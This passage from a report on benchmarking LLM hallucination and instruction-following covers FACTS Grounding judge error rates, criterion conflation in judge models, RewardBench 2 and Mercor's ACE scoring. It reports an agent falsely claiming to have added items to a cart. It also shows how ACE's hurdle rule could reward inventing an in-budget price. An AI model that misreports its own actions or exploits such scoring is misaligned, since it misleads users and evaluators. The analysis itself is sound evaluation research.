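Averaged over the three judges, a is about 0.89 and u about 0.45. A model with 80 per cent of its answers grounded would score about 80, because the two kinds of error happen to cancel out. A model with 60 per cent grounded would score about 71, so a real difference of 20 points would appear as about 9. The calculation assumes that the judges' error rates are the same for every model, and the estimate of u is rough because the test set had only about 62 ungrounded answers.

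Stricter prompts do not solve the problem. When Jacovi and colleagues had GPT-4o check each sentence a second time, the share of ungrounded answers it passed fell from 32 to 18 per cent, but the share of grounded answers it rejected rose from 17 to 39 per cent. Models also rated their own answers about 3 per cent higher than other models' answers, so the researchers used judges from three companies.

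### The second version and its ceiling

Cheng and colleagues kept the same prompts for Grounding v2 in December 2025 but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised the grounding prompt. The same two models now check eligibility. Cheng and colleagues kept the original approach, so presumably both models must find an answer ineligible to disqualify it, but the paper does not state this. They also do not report how well the new judges recognize ineligible answers or what the scores were before disqualification.

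They do report how well the new judges recognize grounded answers. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about 51 per cent of ungrounded answers and GPT-5 about 32 per cent. This is a real improvement, because the three old judges, using the old prompt, passed between 71 and 85 per cent of the ungrounded answers in the same set. The old judges' earlier rates look no worse than the new judges' rates, but they came from different and apparently easier answers. The new judges also rejected 17 and 27 per cent of the grounded answers.

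Those rejections limit how high a model can score. With the new judges, a is about 0.78 and u about 0.42, so a model that gave only grounded and eligible answers should score about 78. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 74.2. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter. The best scores are thus close to what these judges might give a perfect model. This does not show that GPT-5.2 is nearly perfect, because the error rates come from 320 answers by other models, and a model that writes more clearly may get fewer false rejections. But without better judges, a gain of a point or two at the top is hard to interpret.

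Scores from the two versions are not comparable. The *FACTS Grounding* page on the ranking site LLM Stats lists 87.8 for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, presumably from the old judges. Under v2, which uses new judges on the same prompts, the two models scored 74.2 and 69.9. A reader who didn't know the judges had changed would conclude that both models had become much worse at grounding.

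### Separate verdicts on image questions

In FACTS Multimodal, the part of the FACTS suite that deals with images, Cheng and colleagues publish the two verdicts separately as well as combined. For each of about 1,500 questions, human annotators listed relevant facts and marked as essential those that a good answer must include. A judge model then checks whether the answer includes the essential facts (Coverage) and whether anything in it conflicts with the listed facts, the image or common knowledge (No-Contradiction). An answer counts as accurate if it passes both checks.

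One prompt asks for a detailed description of a mural that spells out the first nine letters of the alphabet. The model's answer contains all four essential facts, including that "H" and "I" are yellow and form the word "hi". But it places the artist's name in white text inside the mural, when the name is in black text below it. The answer passes Coverage but fails No-Contradiction, so it is not accurate.

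The last three rows below also show how many answers failed in each way, calculated by subtraction from the published scores.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 59.9% | 68.4% |
| No-Contradiction | 64.7% | 57.3% |
| Accurate (passes both) | 44.1% | 46.1% |
| Fails Coverage only | 20.6% | 11.2% |
| Fails No-Contradiction only | 15.8% | 22.3% |
| Fails both | 19.5% | 20.4% |

The two models' accuracy differs by two points, which is within the margin of error, but GPT-5 more often leaves out something essential, while Gemini 3 Pro more often includes something false. Cheng and colleagues see the same pattern across model families, with Gemini models covering more and GPT models contradicting less. Grok 4 is a more extreme case, with a Coverage score of 57.8, close to GPT-5's, but a No-Contradiction score of only 32.0.

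Coverage is an imperfect measure of responsiveness. One user asks for the genus of a butterfly, and the model answers *Thymelicus* when the correct genus is *Racta*. The answer fails both verdicts because of one mistake, which omits the only essential fact and contradicts it. An eligibility judge would probably still have passed the answer, since it names a genus as the user asked. Some of the answers in the last row of the table are of this kind.

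The judges are more reliable here than in the first version of FACTS Grounding. When Cheng and colleagues compared them with human annotators, the Coverage judge caught 83 per cent of the answers with too few essential facts, and the No-Contradiction judge caught 78 per cent of the contradictions. (The positive class for No-Contradiction is the absence of a contradiction, and for Coverage it is presumably an answer that includes enough of the facts.) The eligibility judges in FACTS Grounding caught at most 37 per cent of ineligible answers. The comparison is loose because the judge models and data differ, but a list of required facts probably helps a great deal. Checking an answer for "introduced in 1949" is easier than deciding whether it is too vague. However, people have to write the list for every question, and more than a third of the judges' negative verdicts were still wrong.

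### Whether judges keep the criteria apart

Separate verdicts are useful only if the judge bases each one on the right criterion. If an invented fact also makes a judge think an answer is badly written or unresponsive, the two scores will be correlated even when the two kinds of failure are not.

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) damaged texts in one respect at a time to test whether judge models keep quality criteria apart. The researchers took 1,000 good texts, mostly summaries and paraphrases, and made 18 kinds of change to each, such as adding spelling mistakes, deleting a sentence or inserting a claim with no support in the source. Judge models then scored the original and damaged versions on 11 criteria. A judge that kept the criteria apart would lower its scores only on the criteria that a change affected. Human annotators checked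 a sample to confirm which criteria each change affected.

The table shows how far GPT-3.5's scores fell on average for four of the changes. Hu and colleagues' most detailed marking guide runs from 1 to 5.

| Change to the text | Fluency | No contradiction | No hallucination | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting fact | 2.80 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 2.52 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 2.17 | 0.23 |
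| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Deleted sentence | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

A conflicting fact lowered the fluency score almost as much as the contradiction score. In the example, the original summary reports a friend's advice that other brands are better than Apple, and the damaged version, which is equally fluent, reports that Apple is the best. When the error was an unsupported addition instead, GPT-3.5 gave a much lower hallucination score but barely changed the fluency score. How badly a judge confuses the criteria may therefore depend on whether a model's hallucinations contradict the source or only add to it.

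Deleting the sentence removed information from the text but hardly changed the informativeness score. This result matters most for the eligibility check. The FACTS Grounding judges showed the same weakness when they passed most unresponsive answers. Omissions seem to be harder for a judge to detect than errors.

GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the score for the right criterion but worse at leaving the other scores unchanged. Hu and colleagues tried several remedies, including an explicit instruction to consider only the stated criterion, but the improvements were slight or inconsistent at best. Even when the researchers left the criterion blank, the judges reacted strongly to contradictions and bad grammar, which suggests that the confusion comes from how the models judge text in general and not from vague definitions.

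These models are now old, but newer ones still show some of the same behaviour. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined 12 judge models that marked student essays on several traits. It measured the residual halo, which is roughly how far a judge's marks for different traits still move together after allowing for how good each essay is. The average was 0.26, with individual judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. One group of trained human raters had almost no residual halo, and another had about as much as the average judge model. Human raters can therefore confuse criteria too, and the amount of confusion depends on the choice of judge.

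### Judges that are good at one check and poor at the other

A judge can also be reliable on one criterion and unreliable on another. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, and ordinary language models acting as judges. In most of the test, the judge must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

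Three of its six parts are relevant here. Factuality has 475 prompts, and some of the wrong answers come from models told to make subtle errors. Precise Instruction Following has 160 prompts with an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u", and a program confirms that only one of the four answers obeys it. Focus, with 495 prompts, is closer to an eligibility check because it tests whether a judge prefers an answer to the actual question over answers to slightly different ones.

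| Judge | Factuality | Precise Instruction Following | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 80.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 54.4 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4 | 57.5 | 84.1 |

Claude Opus 4 was the best of these four at finding the accurate answer and the worst at finding the one that followed the constraint. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the worst on Factuality and second best on constraints. An evaluator who uses one judge for both checks will therefore measure one failure less accurately than the other, and should test the judge on each check separately. Two language models labeled the Factuality answers and people only spot-checked them, so a high Factuality score could partly reflect agreement with those models.

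All four judges scored 80 per cent or more on Focus, and the poorer results of the FACTS eligibility judges may partly reflect a different task. A RewardBench 2 judge compares a good answer with three off-topic ones, while an eligibility judge has to decide whether a single answer is good enough. The missed answers in FACTS may also have been on topic but vague, such as a summary of the wind energy report that left out the specifics.

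### One criterion at a time or all together

Many evaluators give the judge one criterion per request, hoping that its verdict on one won't affect its verdict on another. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), who call this problem "criterion conflation", make separate requests the default in *Autorubric*, an open-source tool for grading with rubrics. To expose the problem, they wrote 100 artificial chatbot conversations in which the criteria sometimes conflict, so that a reply may be factually wrong but sound natural. Separate requests did not make the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, equally reliable on every criterion. It agreed with the reference labels for factual accuracy 87 per cent of the time, but on length it recognized 70 per cent of the replies that were too short and only 14 per cent of those that were too long.

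In their later study of judges, Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two methods. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each graded nine sets of essays, exam answers and chatbot replies, first with one criterion per request and then with the whole rubric at once. Grading the whole rubric at once raised accuracy against human labels in 13 of the 27 comparisons, lowered it in 11 and made no difference in 3.

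Only two of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and both favoured the whole rubric. On essays by English learners, Luna's rate of matching human marks rose from 14 to 20 per cent, and Gemini's rose from 30 to 36 per cent. These rates are still low because both judges marked the essays much more harshly than the human raters did. With the essays excluded, the average differences were close to zero. Separate requests cost about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini, and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek.

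This is fairly strong evidence that grading one criterion at a time does not make recent judges more accurate overall. It is weaker evidence about whether judges confuse the criteria, because a judge can be accurate without grading them independently. Most answers pass both criteria or fail both, so a judge that lets one verdict influence the other will often still be right about both. The confusion causes errors when an answer passes one criterion and fails the other, and ordinary test sets may contain few such answers.

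*Multi-Crit* (2025) looks at those cases with judges that choose between answers to prompts containing images. GPT-4o, GPT-5, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro first judged each criterion in a separate request, then judged all the criteria in one request that told them to treat each one separately. Judging the criteria together generally made the models less sensitive to trade-offs, where one answer is better on one criterion and worse on another, though the effect varied between models.

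A vague but grounded summary involves such a trade-off, as does a detailed answer that meets every constraint with invented facts. Separate requests therefore seem worth the extra cost when an evaluator wants to tell hallucinations from instruction-following failures, even though they may not improve accuracy overall. Evaluators can test the separation with answers that have exactly one known fault. If inserting a false price into a responsive answer lowers its eligibility score, or deleting half of a grounded answer leaves that score unchanged, the judge is not measuring what the evaluator intended.

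## One rubric for both failures in shopping, gaming, food and home repair

Mercor, a company that recruits experts to write tests for AI models, checks for both failures in each line of a rubric. In its benchmark, *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)*, an answer in shopping or gaming gains a point for meeting a criterion, gets nothing for missing it, and loses a point for meeting it only with a claim that its sources don't support. An answer that invents a price therefore scores lower than one that leaves the price out. Mercor adds all the points into a single total, so readers need to know how it is calculated to tell which failure lowered a model's score.

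### The tasks and their rubrics

ACE has 400 hidden tasks, 100 each in shopping, gaming, food and DIY (home repairs and crafts). In the gaming tasks, models only give advice about games, such as which one to buy, how to win it or how to change its rules. The 47 people who wrote the tasks include personal shoppers, chefs, professional gamers and construction workers.

Each task combines a description of the user with a request. Mercor has published 80 further tasks, including the full version of the laptop request. The user works as a concierge at a school in Halifax, Canada, and plays *Total War: Warhammer II* online with a brother whose computer has broken. The user asks for two cheap laptops that run the game without lag, with at least 512 GB of storage, on a budget of 800 dollars after tax.

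The rubric in *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* has nine criteria for this request: two laptops, a price of 800 Canadian dollars or less, a purchase link for each laptop, 512 GB of storage, 8 GB of memory, support for DirectX 11, 64-bit Windows 7 or later, a minimum benchmark score for the processor, and a minimum benchmark score for the graphics card. Every criterion except the number of laptops needs a grounding check.

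Several of these criteria are not explicit requirements. The user never mentions memory or DirectX, and the expert who wrote the rubric had to work out what "without any lag" requires. DIY rubrics also reward safety warnings and advice to consult a professional, which many users would not think to request. A response can therefore fail a criterion in ACE without failing to follow an instruction. A rubric can also miss part of an explicit constraint. The user's budget includes tax, but the price criterion doesn't mention it, so a judge could pass a laptop that costs more than 800 dollars with tax.

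In *Introducing the AI Consumer Index* (Foody, Nitski and Vidgen, 2025), every rubric has at least one hurdle, a criterion that captures the user's main goal. An answer that fails a hurdle scores zero for the whole task. Without this rule, an answer that recommends the wrong product could still earn points because the product costs less than 50 dollars. The hurdle is similar to the eligibility check in FACTS Grounding, but it is much stricter in the laptop task. Price is the hurdle there, so an answer that recommends an 805-dollar laptop scores zero.

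### How an answer gets its score

A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grades each criterion separately. In food and DIY it decides only whether the answer meets the criterion, which earns 1 or 0. In shopping and gaming it follows up to three steps:

1. If the content of the answer does not meet the criterion, the score is 0 and grading of that criterion ends.
2. If the answer meets the criterion and the criterion needs no grounding check, the score is +1.
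3. If the criterion does need a check, the score is +1 when the web sources support the claim and −1 when they do not.

For the grounding check, Mercor's software collects the links in the answer and those the model's search tool lists as used. A language model extracts the main claims and matches them to the relevant links. The software then downloads the pages, including Reddit threads and transcripts of YouTube videos, and the judge compares the claims with them. Mercor applies the stricter rule for unknown claims, so even a correct price scores −1 if no source supports it.

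Applied to the price of one laptop, with an 800-dollar limit, the steps give these results:

| Price in the answer | Price on the shop's page | Score for the price criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 749 dollars | 749 dollars | +1 |
| 699 dollars | 789 dollars | −1 |
| 699 dollars | 1,049 dollars | −1 |
| 949 dollars | 949 dollars | 0 |
| 899 dollars | 1,049 dollars | 0 |

The method separates grounded from invented prices only when the stated price is within budget. The answer that invents a price of 899 dollars fails at step one, so the judge never compares the price with the page, and the answer scores the same as the one that correctly reports 949 dollars. The two answers that give a price of 699 dollars also score the same, although one laptop is within budget and the other costs far too much. ACE therefore misses some hallucinations, and it doesn't record when an invention also hides the fact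 that a constraint was broken.

If an answer passes the hurdle, its score for the task depends on S, the number of criteria that earn +1, U, the number that earn −1, and n, the number of criteria in the rubric:

score = (S − U) / n.

An answer to the laptop request that soundly meets six of the nine criteria and omits the other three scores 6/9, or 67 per cent. If it instead claims to meet those three with invented details, it scores (6 − 3)/9, or 33 per cent. The penalty seems sensible because a shopper can look up a missing detail but may act on a false one.

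The single score does not show what went wrong, however. Four quite different answers all score 33 per cent:

| Sound | Omitted | Invented | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 33% |

The answer in the top row is fairly complete, but a third of it is made up. The one in the bottom row is factual but leaves out most of what the user needs.

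The one-point penalty also sets an implicit confidence threshold of 0.5, as in Kalai and colleagues' proposal, but Mercor does not tell the models about it. A model that follows the usual incentive to guess will therefore lose points in shopping.

### An invented price at the hurdle

The incentive is different when the criterion is a hurdle. The published description does not directly specify how an answer is scored when it clears a hurdle with an invented claim, but it gives −100 per cent as the theoretical minimum score in shopping and gaming. An answer gets that score if every criterion needs a grounding check and it hallucinates all the required information. Since every rubric has a hurdle, and failing it gives the whole task a score of zero, −100 per cent is possible only if an invented claim passes the hurdle and then scores −1.

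Two answers to the laptop request could name the same laptop and meet the other eight criteria, but give different prices. The answer that correctly reports a price of 949 dollars fails the hurdle and scores 0 per cent. The answer that invents a price of 699 dollars passes the hurdle, loses one point for the invention and scores (8 − 1)/9, or 78 per cent. Under this reading, a model scores higher by replacing an over-budget price with a false one within budget. The same holds for any answer whose other criteria are worth more than one point in total.

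The rule is risky if developers use ACE to train models, because it rewards made-up claims about the most important requirement. It also affects the leaderboard, although the published results do not show how often. One remedy would be to keep the penalty for an ungrounded hurdle claim but award no points for the other criteria. The answer with the invented price would then score −1/9, or −11 per cent, which is below the honest answer's zero.

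Hurdles can also hide made-up details, because an answer that fails a hurdle scores zero even if everything else in it is made up. In an answer that passes, the same made-up details would lower the score, possibly below zero.

The hurdles lower models' scores by about 21 per cent on average. Models pass hurdles about as often as other criteria, but a model that fails one gets no credit for the task. The drop is similar for every model, from 19.5 per cent for o3 Pro to 24.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the top five stay in the same order without the hurdles.

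### Results in the four domains

Mercor tested ten models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the end of November 2025. All of them had web search and, where the setting was available, high reasoning effort. Each model answered every task eight times, which produced 32,000 answers and more than 220,000 verdicts. These are the average scores for six of the models, from *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)*:

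| Model | Overall | Food | Gaming | DIY | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56.1% | 70.1% | 57.5% | 55.4% | 41.7% |
| o3 Pro | 55.2% | 60.2% | 61.3% | 54.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.1% | 59.1% | 61.0% | 55.8% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.7% | 58.4% | 50.9% | 44.8% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.3% | 45.4% | 39.1% | 38.9% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.9% | 42.9% | 28.5% | 40.5% | 15.7% |

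The best scores are 70.1 per cent in food, 61.3 in gaming, 55.8 in DIY and 45.4 in shopping. The order of the leading models means little, because the scores of o3 Pro and GPT-5.1 are well inside the 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-5's overall score (52.8 to 59.4). Foody and colleagues name GPT-5.1 as the leader with 56.1 per cent, but the technical report gives that score to GPT-5. GPT-5.1 does come first on the 80 public tasks.

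Differences within a domain are even less certain, because each domain has only 100 tasks. In gaming, DIY and shopping, the top two models are less than a point apart. In food, GPT-5 leads by ten points, but its confidence interval still overlaps slightly with o3 Pro's.

Gemini 3 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 13 points in food, 12 in gaming and 6 in DIY, but their shopping scores differ by less than the margin of error. Shopping has the most grounding checks, and Gemini 3 Pro fails far more of them than Claude Opus 4.5 does.

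One answer is also a poor guide to how well a model will do on its next attempt. Across the eight attempts at a task, scores had an average standard deviation of 16.4 points. Hurdles and negative points both contribute to this variation, since changing one detail can make an answer fail several criteria. Averaging eight attempts makes the leaderboard steadier, but shoppers usually ask only once, so the variation still affects them.

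### Where shopping answers lose their points

Mercor also labels each criterion by type, and these results show why a model can appear to handle a shopping request well and still score badly. Scores run from −100 to 100.

| Model | Number of items | Price | Product or shop features | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82 | 23 | 21 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 12 | 20 | −6 |
| o3 Pro | 80 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
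| Claude Opus 4.1 | 75 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81 | −19 | −17 | −24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81 | −28 | −25 | −54 |

Gemini 3 Pro scores 81 for recommending the right number of items but −54 for links to them. If a user asks for two laptops with links, it usually names two laptops, but often at least one link doesn't work or doesn't support the answer. An evaluation that checked only for two laptops and two links would give this answer a high score.

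A negative score sets limits on how often a model's claims were ungrounded. Let x be the share of criteria of one type that the model met soundly, and y the share it met only with ungrounded claims. The score is x − y, and x + y cannot exceed 1. For Gemini 3 Pro's links, x − y = −0.54, so y must be between 0.54 (if no answer met the criterion soundly) and 0.77 (if every answer included links).

For GPT-5.1's links, the same calculation puts y between 0 and about 0.43. Gemini 3 Pro therefore failed the grounding check on links more often than GPT-5.1, whatever their rates of omission. The price scores alone do not show which model failed the check more often on prices, because the possible ranges of y overlap (0.28 to 0.64 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0 to 0.39 for GPT-5.1).

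Scores near zero are the hardest to interpret. A model gets zero for links if it never provides any, but also if half of its answers have sound links and half have bad ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 Pro have almost the same near-zero score on links, but o3 Pro's answers reached the grounding check much more often across shopping and gaming as a whole. So o3 Pro's score is more likely to come from sound and bad links cancelling out, while omissions probably explain more of Claude Opus 4.1's. Publishing x and y separately would show how much each factor contributes.

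Links are much less of a problem in gaming than in shopping, with GPT-5 scoring 70 in gaming and 4 in shopping. Pages about games may change less often than product listings, and the tasks may expect different kinds of link. In Mercor's *ACE Dataset*, the public set of tasks, shopping criteria have an extra label for whether they concern a shop or a product, and the grading software uses this label to verify purchase links. Compatibility is harder for most models in gaming, where scores range from 17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 60 for GPT-5.1.

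Food and DIY have no negative points, so low scores there come from unmet criteria. In DIY, every model scores at least 88 for giving step-by-step instructions, but none exceeds 58 for safety warnings or 51 for recommending a professional. In food, GPT-5 scores 96 for providing a shopping or ingredient list and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 40, which helps explain their gap of almost 25 points in that domain.

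### Why the domain totals are not hallucination rates

Mercor checks grounding on 74 per cent of shopping criteria, 42 per cent of gaming criteria and none of the food or DIY criteria, so the domain scores cannot show that models hallucinate least about food and most about shopping.

The effect of this difference is large. Suppose a model meets a share m of the criteria in every domain, that a share g of these get a grounding check, and that a share i of the checked claims are ungrounded. Ignoring hurdles, its expected score is

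m × [(1 − g) + g(1 − i) − gi] = m × (1 − 2gi).

Now imagine a model that behaves identically in all four domains, meeting 80 per cent of the criteria and inventing 30 per cent of the claims that need support:

| Domain | Criteria with a grounding check | Score of the imaginary model | Best real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0% | 80% | 70.1% |
| DIY | 0% | 80% | 55.8% |
| Gaming | 42% | 60% | 61.3% |
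| Shopping | 74% | 44% | 45.4% |

The imaginary model scores 36 points lower in shopping than in food even though it hallucinates equally often in both. The close match with the best real scores in gaming and shopping is partly luck, since the calculation leaves out hurdles. But unequal grounding checks alone could produce a gap as large as the real one between food and shopping. They cannot explain the low DIY scores, because DIY has no grounding checks. DIY rubrics are the longest, averaging almost 11 criteria compared with about five in shopping, and they reward many details that models tend to leave out.

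Food and DIY have no such checks, but answers there can still contain inventions. A model might claim that a brand of stock is gluten-free or give the wrong drying time for a wall filler. If the rubric includes the correct drying time, the answer scores 0 on that criterion, just as it would if it had omitted the time. If the rubric does not mention drying time, the error does not affect the score. Such mistakes can do more harm than a wrong laptop price, especially when they concern allergies or electrical repairs.

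### Comparing models on grounding

Grounding pass rates measure hallucination better than the totals do. Among claims that reached the grounding check, GPT-5.1 had the highest pass rate, at 70.8 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest, at 38.0 per cent, even though it came fifth out of ten models overall.

Even these rates are based on a different set of claims for each model, because the judge checks a criterion only after the answer has met it. Based on the published averages, shopping and gaming contain about 613 criteria that need a check, or roughly 4,900 possible checks over eight attempts. The judge made 2,517 of these checks for Claude Opus 4.1 (about 51 per cent) and 4,209 for o3 Pro (about 86 per cent).

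A model can therefore get a higher pass rate by making only easy claims. Suppose two assistants face the same 100 criteria that need a check:

| | Cautious assistant | Fuller assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met soundly | 40 | 62 |
| Criteria met with ungrounded claims | 10 | 28 |
| Criteria not met | 50 | 10 |
| Grounding pass rate | 80% | 69% |
| ACE score | 30% | 34% |

If the fuller assistant's answers include everything in the cautious assistant's, the two are equally reliable on the 50 criteria that both met. The fuller assistant has a lower pass rate only because it also attempted 40 harder ones. It gives the shopper more reliable information but also more made-up information, and neither the pass rate nor the ACE score shows both. It would be fairer to compare the two on the criteria that both met and report separately how many each attempted.

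*The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* also compares each model's pass rate on grounded criteria with its pass rate on all criteria. Gemini 3 Pro does 27.6 points worse on the grounded ones and Gemini 2.5 Pro 11.6 points worse, while Claude Opus 4.5 does 12.0 points better and Claude Opus 4.1 does 9.3 points better. This suggests that the Claude models lost points mainly by not meeting criteria and that Gemini 3 Pro lost them more through unsupported claims. The difference measures only relative strength, so a model can improve it by getting worse at the other criteria.

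### Prompts that invite claims of compliance

The experts' first prompts were often short and did not specify that the answer should include prices or links. Models left these out, and Mercor decided it was unfair to penalize them for it, so it added a sentence to most prompts. In shopping prompts, Mercor asked the model to state whether each product meets each requirement and to include links and, where relevant, prices. Food and most gaming prompts have similar additions, but DIY prompts have none because Mercor considered them specific enough.

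Mercor acknowledges that explicitly asking models to confirm compliance is somewhat unrealistic and probably raises scores. It may also raise the number of hallucinations, since a model that would not have mentioned a laptop's graphics card, and would have scored 0, now has to comment on it and scores −1 if its assurance is unsupported. The results therefore describe how models respond to a request that ordinary shoppers seldom make.

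The addition helps measurement because it makes it hard for an answer to break a constraint without mentioning it. The model must either state that the laptop has too little storage, which fails the criterion, or claim that it has enough, which the judge can check.

In shopping, an answer that recommends several products meets a criterion only if every product meets it and all the relevant claims are grounded. If one of three prices is invented, the whole price criterion scores −1. Mercor introduced this rule to stop models from gaining credit by listing many products when only some fit.

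This applies response-level scoring to a single criterion, which puts longer lists at a disadvantage. If each product's price has an independent 90 per cent chance of being grounded, and all stated prices are within budget, the expected score for the price criterion is 0.80 for one product, 0.62 for two, 0.46 for three and 0.18 for five. A task that requires five gifts is therefore harder than one that requires a single spare part, even for a model that is equally accurate about each product.

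The rule also means the share of failed criteria overstates the share of bad links or prices. At most 77 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's link criteria in shopping failed the grounding check. If every answer had three links and each link failed independently, a failure rate of about 39 per cent per link would produce that figure, because all three links would work in only about 23 per cent of answers (0.61^3 ≈ 0.23).

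### How reliable the scores are

The grounding checks depend on software that must read a very wide range of websites. Mercor noticed a small number of errors as a result, but gives no error rate. If the software cannot read a page properly, an accurate claim could look invented. Such an error changes +1 to −1, which lowers the score on an average shopping rubric by about 38 points. The three companies also report their models' search sources in different formats, which Mercor converts to a common one. If the conversion works less well for one company, its models will look less grounded than they are.

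Prices are a particular problem because they can change after a model answers and before the software opens the page. Mercor collected the answers around Black Friday, when many shops run short sales. It also acknowledges that shopping tasks go out of date as products and websites change, and says the benchmark will need regular updates and new runs.

Errors in the other direction are also likely. The judge models in FACTS Grounding passed between a third and a half of ungrounded answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro may accept some unsupported claims in ACE. The published account does not compare Gemini's verdicts with human ones, so it is unclear whether reported hallucination is too high or too low.

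The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the ten models tested. Judge models often favour their own answers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro came last overall, so any favouritism did not help it much. A modest bias towards Google's models probably did not change Gemini 3 Pro's rank either, because its score was more than seven points away from those of the models directly above and below it. A bias could still affect the gaps between companies' scores.

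Mercor also mentions limits in what the tasks represent. Users rarely explain their circumstances and priorities in one message, and Mercor suggests that conversations that reveal these gradually would be more realistic. The benchmark covers text only, and Mercor planned to add domains such as travel and consumer finance. Publishing 80 tasks and the grading method makes it easier for developers to train for the test without making models more useful. Scores were 1.3 to 4.8 points higher on the public tasks than on the hidden ones, and no model's rank differed by more than two places. The two sets seem similar enough for outside researchers to use the public one, although it is small.

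### What has happened to ACE since 2025

Mercor does not appear to have published ACE scores for newer models. Foody, Vidgen and Nitski (2026) still described ACE as one of the company's benchmarks in *Introducing APEX-Agents* in January, and Mercor updated the public tasks in April. But by November, neither Mercor's list of current tests, *APEX Benchmarks*, nor its *Benchmarking methodology* included ACE. The company now tests new models mainly on professional work such as accounting and software engineering.

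The results therefore describe models that their developers have since replaced, and they provide little evidence of how often current models invent prices. The grading method is still relevant. In September 2026, Mercor (2026) addressed a related problem in APEX-Agents, a test of long professional tasks, by revising it so that it no longer rewards noncommittal answers. ACE already had some protection against this, because an answer with several products passes a criterion only if every product meets it.

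Mercor does publish recent scores for instruction following alone, on AdvancedIF, the benchmark with expert-written rubrics. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads with 86.7 per cent, followed by Gemini 3.6 Flash with 85.3. These scores don't measure whether Google's newer models have also become better at grounding prices and links, which was Gemini 3 Pro's main weakness in ACE.

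## Shopping agents checked against a catalogue and a cart

Mercor's software has to download web pages to check a shopping answer, and it cannot always read them. Some researchers avoid this problem by simulating the shop, which gives them a record of every product's price, stock and description, the items the customer wants, and every action the agent takes. If an agent states that it added a kettle to the cart, a program can check whether it did.

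In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) built a shop with 10,000 products. They tested eight agents, all based on models that anyone can download, in 160 trials each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer and was also the main judge.

### The target cart and the schedule

Each trial has a hidden target cart, a list of products and quantities that the simulated customer wants to buy. The agent has to work out the list from the conversation. Every product on it is in stock, so an agent that reports no match has missed a product the shop sells.

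A schedule determines when the customer first asks for each item. Some customers give the whole list at once, some wait until one item is in the cart before naming the next, and some ask about an item, put off the decision and return to it later. The schedule keeps the scoring fair, because a search in the second turn should not count as a failure for missing an item the customer first mentions in the ninth.

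After the trial, a program reconstructs the cart from the log of actions. Let m be the number of wanted units in the cart, counting no more of each product than the customer asked for. Then

cart precision = m / (all units in the cart),

cart recall = m / (all units in the target cart).

Suppose the customer wants two identical laptops and a mouse, and the agent's cart contains one laptop, the mouse and two cables. Two items match, so m is 2, precision is 2/4, or 50 per cent, and recall is 2/3, or 67 per cent. Exact-cart success requires the right products in the right quantities and nothing else.

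Recall and precision separate missing items from unwanted ones. In one trial, a customer asked Qwen3.5 35B for shirts and sneakers. The target cart had 15 different products, but the agent's cart had 28, including nine units of a sneaker when the customer wanted one. Recall was 100 per cent and precision was 34 per cent. An evaluator who checked only for missing items would have passed this cart.

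### Three kinds of claim

To measure hallucination, a judge model extracts the claims from the agent's messages and sorts them into actions, numbers and product attributes. A program checks action claims against the log, and a claim with no matching action counts as a "phantom action". It also checks prices, stock levels and totals against the catalogue and the reconstructed cart. Attribute claims, such as a shirt's fabric, go to the judge, which compares them with the product's catalogue entry. If V is the set of checkable claims and B is the set of claims that fail, the overall score is

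H = 1 − |B|/|V|.

Suppose an agent makes ten claims: two about actions, four about numbers and four about attributes. If one action never happened and one attribute is invented, H is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The separate error rates are 1/2 for actions, 0 for numbers and 1/4 for attributes. If the agent also quoted ten correct prices, H would rise to 1 − 2/20 = 0.9 despite the same two errors. The separate rates are more informative than H because the extra prices would leave them unchanged.

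A phantom action, where an agent claims to have done something it did not do, can be both a hallucination and an instruction-following failure. In one trial, a customer asked Qwen3 30B to add a cap and a beanie to the cart. The agent replied that it had added both, but the log contained no matching action at that point, and the customer then had to report that the cart had not changed. A judge without the log might have believed the agent.

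Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde also examined how much of the evaluation still needs a model. With the full record, fixed rules can answer five of their ten questions, including whether the cart is exact and whether a search found an item the customer had already requested. Three questions need both rules and a model. For example, a model must extract a claim about a price before a program can check it. The other two, whether the catalogue supports an attribute and how frustrated the customer is, depend on a model's judgement. With only the final cart, fixed rules could answer just two of the ten.

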